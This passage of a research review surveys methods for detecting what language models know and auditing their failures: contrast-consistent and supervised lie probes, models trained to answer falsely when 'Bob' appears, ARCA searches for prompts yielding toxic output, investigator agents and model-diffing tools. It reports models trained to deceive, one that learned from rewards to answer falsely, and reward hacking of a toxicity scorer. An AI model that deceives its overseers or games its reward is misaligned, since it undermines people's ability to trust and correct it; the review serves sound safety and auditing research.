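Burns had anticipated part of this. He saw CCS as a first component of a larger plan, and he expected a model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, such as what the model itself takes to be true and what a person would say. Researchers could list these features and tell them apart. For example, on questions that no person can answer, the feature for what a person would say should indicate uncertainty, while the feature for what the model takes to be true should indicate confidence. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the list would be long, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Burns's plan is feasible with a few such features, but much less so with hundreds.

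Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractions before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two versions of each question, which should cancel out truth and leave whatever the versions share, such as the word "Banana". They then grouped similar averages and subtracted each group's means from its activations. When the prompts contained distracting words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%. A supervised probe reached 94%.

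They also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. In Mistral-7B, only a few probes learned Alice's stated opinion, and the experiment about companies failed to replicate on three models. But their repair made almost no difference when a change in the prompt altered which answers the model would favour. On a set of tricky claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. With the repair, the figures were 65% and 76%. If the probe had found what the model knows, this change in the prompt should not have affected its accuracy.

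In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, whose funders included Open Philanthropy, built a better test of whether a model retains knowledge when it gives false answers. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a specific mistake when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for instance, the model learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 21 + 32 = 63.

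They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check only simple answers from a model that is behaving well. The best supervised probe closed 75% of the gap in performance between a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, while CCS closed 54%. So the models represented the truth even while giving false answers, and simple probes could find much of it.

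The result was less encouraging for unsupervised methods. CCS is attractive mainly because it can learn from questions nobody can label, but when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it closed only 15% of the gap. Varying the wording of the prompts also hurt CCS. On Mistral 7B, the share of the gap it closed fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely learned to track the model's output instead of the truth, as supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers.

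A "quirky" model is an easier case than one that has learned to deceive its overseers, because its errors follow a simple rule and the training that produced them changed the model only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all of the model's parameters instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on supervised probes for detecting deception, and their scores range from perfect to worse than guessing. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the measure Pan and colleagues used for their detectors, on which guessing scores 0.5. *Rift* (2026) reports a perfect 1.000 for a lie probe on a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, even when the probe was trained on geography and tested on science or history. But there were only twelve facts per subject, and all the lies came from the same kind of prompt. *Rift*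 warns that the probe may therefore have learned to recognise the prompt rather than the lies.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which truth probes' average score on new subjects fell to 0.376 after the models were trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Another study found a score of 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. Both scores are worse than guessing, so the probes tended to rank false statements above true ones. These results might seem to suggest that the models had stopped representing the truth.

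*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that this doesn't follow. When a model answers honestly, what is true and what it is about to say are the same, so a probe trained only on honest answers may track either. If the probe tracks the model's answers, it will be wrong nearly every time the model lies. In the paper's experiments, probes trained only on honest answers scored close to zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive answers scored 1.000 on the same models. One of these models had learned from its rewards to answer falsely, and did so in every relevant test. The paper didn't repeat the earlier studies, so the probe failures they reported may have other causes. Training on a mixture also requires answers that researchers already know are lies. They can produce these by instructing a model to lie, but they can't be sure that a probe trained on them would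 catch every lie a model tells without being instructed to.

Researchers still use CCS, mostly as a point of comparison or a starting point for new methods. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements that models make up, includes CCS among its detectors and uses labelled examples to decide which end of the scale means "true". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS with further measures. Schouten and Bloem replaced its training procedure with a direct calculation, which finds a direction in which the two versions of a question nearly cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary in that direction. Their method is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting values. It also helps identify datasets that are unsuitable because their pairs differ in more than truth. On one such dataset, which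 tests whether one text follows from another, ordinary CCS was right only 54% of the time.

A more recent method also needs no labels, but it does not use activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, again including Burns, had a model label a set of examples itself. Their program starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, favouring sets in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and for checking solutions to maths problems. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless.

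Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. But the method finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing.

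The new method also gives up part of Burns and colleagues' 2022 aim. They avoided the model's outputs because those might be misleading, whereas the new method relies on the model's predictions of which label comes next. This works well for a model that has the relevant knowledge and will use it when given suitable examples. Wen and colleagues did not test the method on a model that had learned to give false answers, such as Mallen and colleagues' Bob.

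## Can software find a model's failures and describe what sets two bodies of text apart?

Developers can use probes to look for problems inside a model, or they can read what it writes. But a popular model writes far more than anyone can read, and its worst failures may be rare. Steinhardt's group worked on two ways to automate this work. One searches for prompts that make a model fail in a way the auditor has specified. The other compares two large sets of text and describes in words how they differ, so nobody has to know beforehand what to look for.

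### Auditing as a search problem

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan, Aditi Raghunathan and Steinhardt treated auditing as an optimisation problem. The auditor writes an objective φ, a formula that gives high scores to the behaviour of interest. To find cases where a model abruptly changes language, for instance, φ can reward a French prompt paired with an English output. A program then looks for a prompt x and an output o that solve:

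maximise φ(x, o), subject to f(x) = o

Here f(x) is what the model writes after x if it always picks the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). Without the constraint, any French phrase paired with any English phrase would qualify.

Text makes this hard because it is discrete. A program can raise a temperature slightly and see whether the score improves, but there is nothing between "cat" and "dog" to try. Few prompts produce any given behaviour, and the constraint is all or nothing, so a near miss gives no hint of where to look next. Jones and his co-authors therefore replaced the constraint with a second term:

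maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the probability the model gives to output o after prompt x, and λ sets how much this probability counts. A prompt that makes the output slightly more likely now scores better, even if the model still wouldn't produce that output.

Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time and leaves the others fixed. Scoring every possible replacement exactly would take one run of the model per token, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens. ARCA takes a shortcut at each position:

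1. It estimates the score of every token at once. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in them. This gives a linear estimate for every token, but the estimate gets worse further from its starting point. ARCA averages the estimates from several randomly chosen starting points.
2. For a token in the output, it adds the exact probability that the model would write this token after the preceding ones. The gradient leaves this out, but a single run of the model supplies it for every token.
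3. It computes the exact score of the few most promising tokens and keeps the best.

Jones and his co-authors audited the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, which makes a single linear estimate from the current token, and with GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over tokens instead of the tokens themselves. In most tests, they fixed the output in advance, and the program had to find a short prompt that produced it.

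| Target output | Model | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments of three tokens | GPT-2 | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Names of US senators | GPT-2 | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| Names of US senators, lower-case prompts only | GPT-2 | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| Names of US senators | GPT-J | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| Names of US senators, lower-case prompts only | GPT-J | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

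The first row counts only comments for which at least one method found a prompt in some run. Over all the three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded, though some comments may have no prompt to find.

In a harder test, the program had to find a harmless prompt that led to a toxic output, with no particular output specified. ARCA regularly succeeded and AutoPrompt never did, because AutoPrompt has no equivalent of the second step and picks output tokens without considering the tokens before them. When φ relied on a neural network that rates toxicity, the result was reward hacking, as the search found text that the network wrongly rated as toxic. Jones and his co-authors therefore used a cruder score that adds up ratings of single tokens.

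An auditor could use some of the results directly. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represented Texas, and it named Rick Scott as governor of Florida after he had left office. It also made derogatory statements about groups of people after prompts that weren't toxic. But an auditor learns little from a search that finds nothing, because the method can't prove that a failure is absent. The method also needs the model's gradients, which most companies don't give to outsiders.

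### Odd prompts and ordinary use

Many of ARCA's prompts were gibberish. Jones and his co-authors got more natural ones by rewarding fluency and holding the first few words fixed, then chose which examples to discuss. Even so, the French prompts that led to English were mostly strings of fragments that no French speaker would type. A developer could reasonably object that such failures will never affect a user, and that gibberish is easy to detect and block.

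There is some evidence that the failures carry over from one model to another. Jones and his co-authors took 100 prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, which began with the same token in half the cases and wrote something toxic in a fifth. Having to type gibberish also won't deter people who want to misuse a model. For ordinary use, though, an odd prompt shows only that a failure is possible, and an auditor also needs to know how often it will happen.

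Small tests can miss rare failures that appear once a model is widely used. If a model fails once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching the failure, but a billion queries from users will produce about a thousand failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted behaviour, then used the largest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over far more queries than they had tested.

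Later work has also made the prompts more natural. Much of it comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that Steinhardt co-founded. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that bring out a chosen response in another, the target. They first trained the investigator to reconstruct ordinary prompts from the target's responses to them. They then had it write several prompts for each response and trained it to favour those that made the response more likely.

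On its own, this second stage tends to converge on a single strategy. For example, to get the target to say "over the lazy dog", the investigator may ask it to repeat the phrase. Later rounds of training therefore penalise prompts that earlier investigators would have written, so the new investigator learns to use different ones, such as "The quick brown fox jumps". Investigators trained this way got the target to make up facts in 85% of attempts. That figure measures how well the search works, and the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower.

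Very rare behaviour is also hard to find because the investigator gets almost no reward to learn from. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 100 will nearly always contain none, and a slightly better prompt will look just as bad. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, describes a remedy called the propensity bound. This is a lower bound on the target's true rate, computed from the responses of a second model that is more inclined to show the behaviour. It rises gradually as prompts improve. According to Transluce's entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5.

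The largest collection so far is *WeirdChat*, by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), with over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts from six models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the published examples begin with a message that a real person might send. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and other models encouraged users to harm themselves. Some behaviours appear in 1% of responses to their prompts and others in nearly all of them. A search selected these prompts, so the rates don't show how often users encounter the behaviours.

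Chowdhury and colleagues also had trouble with their scoring. A language model judged each response by a list of yes-or-no questions, and the search often found gaps in the list. The first version for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. People reviewed what the search had found, and a language model rewrote the questions until its judgments consistently matched theirs. This makes the catalogue more trustworthy, but it requires some of the human reading that automation was supposed to save.

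### Proposing a description and checking it

All these searches need someone to name the behaviour first. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Steinhardt took two sets of text and looked for what was more often true of one than the other. The sets might be a model's training data and the messages it later receives, or last year's opinions and this year's.

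One model proposed descriptions and another checked them. The proposer, GPT-3, could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once, so it received five texts from each set and suggested how the sets differed. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidates. The checker, a question-answering model, then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set, and judged whether each description fitted one text better than the other. The system returned the five candidates that best separated the sets.

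Suppose a description fits 70% of the texts in set A and 20% of those in set B, a gap of 50 percentage points. Someone who used it to sort an equal mix of the two, assigning texts that match the description to A and the rest to B, would correctly sort 70% of the A texts and 80% of the B texts, or 75% overall. In general, the accuracy is (1 + gap)/2, so a description that fits both sets equally often gets 50%.

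Comparing pairs gives the same figure. The description fits only the A text in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs and only the B text in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The other 38% are ties, which count half, so the total is 56% + 19% = 75%.

GPT-3 wasn't built for this task, so Zhong and his co-authors fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small set of examples. They put together 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each, and paid crowd workers to remove any that didn't fit. They fine-tuned the checker on the same material. Then they tested the system on 54 existing classification tasks for which people had described what one class had in common.

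| System | Tasks with a close match among its five descriptions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 7% |
| The same, with the checker | 31% |
| The same, with the checker and a fine-tuned proposer | 61% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, with the checker | 76% |

The researchers themselves rated the matches, without knowing which system had produced each description. The best system scores 76% when allowed five attempts, but 59% when only its top-ranked description counts.

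Some of the system's descriptions were wrong. For questions that ask about an entity, its best description was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'". Others were correct but uninformative, such as describing spam messages as spam. In six of the 54 tasks, the system's best description was unrelated to the human one, but in two of those the system's was the correct one. Researchers had been using one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the dataset's two halves as film reviews and plot summaries, which is where the sentences had come from.

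The method also found a shortcut in a well-known spam dataset, where the spam contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and his co-authors trained a classifier on this data, and it reached 99% accuracy. They then gave it ten of their own work messages that contained links. It marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links.

### Telling the system what the user wants to know

Two sets of text usually differ in many ways, and the most obvious difference may not interest the user. A doctor comparing patients' reports on two drugs, for example, wants to find differences in side effects, not spelling. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt.

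They tested this on 300 artificial problems, each with a decoy. In one, set A is mostly about sports and entirely in English, set B is mostly about art and entirely in French, and the user asks about topic, so the difference in language is the decoy. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system gave the right answer only 27% of the time. Accuracy fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the checker and 5% without either.

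Zhong and colleagues also collected 675 real problems from business, health, politics and other fields. Stating the goal raised the share of fully relevant proposals from 52% to 79%. The system produced 3,296 findings. Checking them with people was expensive, so the researchers picked 21 that looked relevant and likely to hold up. Of these, 13 remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many findings at once. The other findings would probably do worse, because the researchers chose these 21 for their promise.

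The automatic checker roughly matched human judgement, with a rank correlation of 71%, but it exaggerated differences. It found that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline, by 38 percentage points. Human readers put the gap at 16 points, which means that using this difference to tell the two sets of reviews apart would work only 58% of the time. The system also repeated itself in different words. A true difference can still mislead. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did, but this might only mean that women mention people more often in general.

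### Comparing images and models

The same two steps work on pictures. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, by Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), introduces VisDiff, in which one model writes captions, GPT-4 proposes differences from 20 captions per set, and a third model scores how well each proposal fits every image. The system was tested on 150 pairs of image sets with known differences, with half credit for partial matches. Its top proposal scored 88% on easy pairs, such as dogs versus cats in a park, and 61% on hard ones, such as yoga versus meditation in the mountains.

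Dunlap and colleagues then used VisDiff to compare the ImageNet photo collection with ImageNetV2, a copy made by repeating the original procedure. Models trained on ImageNet are nonetheless 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2. VisDiff's top-ranked description of the newer photos was "photos taken from Instagram". This is plausible because some of them date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast, but it remains a conjecture because the researchers didn't test whether such photos cause the drop in accuracy.

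If the two sets of text come from two language models, the method can describe how the models differ. This helps a developer who has changed a model for one purpose and wants to know what else changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding these differences. One has a language model list the differences between pairs of responses and then groups them, much like VibeCheck, an earlier method by Dunlap, Steinhardt and others. The other, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), has a model read the responses, breaks down its activations into recognisable features, and finds which features appear more often for each model's responses.

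The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, though the language model's descriptions were less tied to particular symbols. Both found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts but identified the right model every time it applied. Only the language-model method detected that this model's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

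Neither method detected the assumption of a model trained to treat its user as a woman. They correctly reported that its responses were shorter and worse. The model never stated the assumption in the responses they compared, so no method that reads only the output could have found it in those responses. Kempf and colleagues concluded that these methods aren't ready to serve as safety audits on their own.

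Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, put more work into avoiding false findings. Their checker scores responses to new prompts with the model's identity hidden, and they apply a statistical correction meant to keep false findings to 5% of those reported. To test the method, they secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a personality, using 36 personalities with four runs each. In every run, at least one description identified the personality.

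That is a lenient standard, since each run produced about 35 descriptions that passed the statistical test. On average, 65% of them matched the personality. The rest mostly described related but vaguer traits, yet they still separated the two models well, with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the matching descriptions. So a description can pass a strict test and still miss what changed.

### Agents that run the whole audit

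In recent tools, AI agents do more of the work. They form a guess about a model, test it and try again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. A second agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of the tests measured what they were supposed to.

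*AuditBench* (2026) compares the tools such agents use, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set. Some tools read or alter the target's activations, while others only send it varied prompts. The agents did best with the tools that only send prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence when used alone didn't help an agent much, so a high score for a probe or a search method doesn't guarantee a better audit.

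Transluce applies the propose-and-check idea to agent transcripts, which can each be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (Transluce, *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*). Its tool, Docent, can ask the same question about every transcript, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and then group the answers by cause (Transluce, *Analysis Plans*). The final report cites the run behind each claim so that a person can check it (Transluce, *Docent Agent*).

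Auditors have a known answer to look for when a behaviour has been planted, but not when they study failures in released models. Anthropic warned in 2026 against reading too much into how often its audits turn up a failure. The search deliberately targets failures and adapts its scenarios to the models it is using at the time, so another model may look safer only because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.
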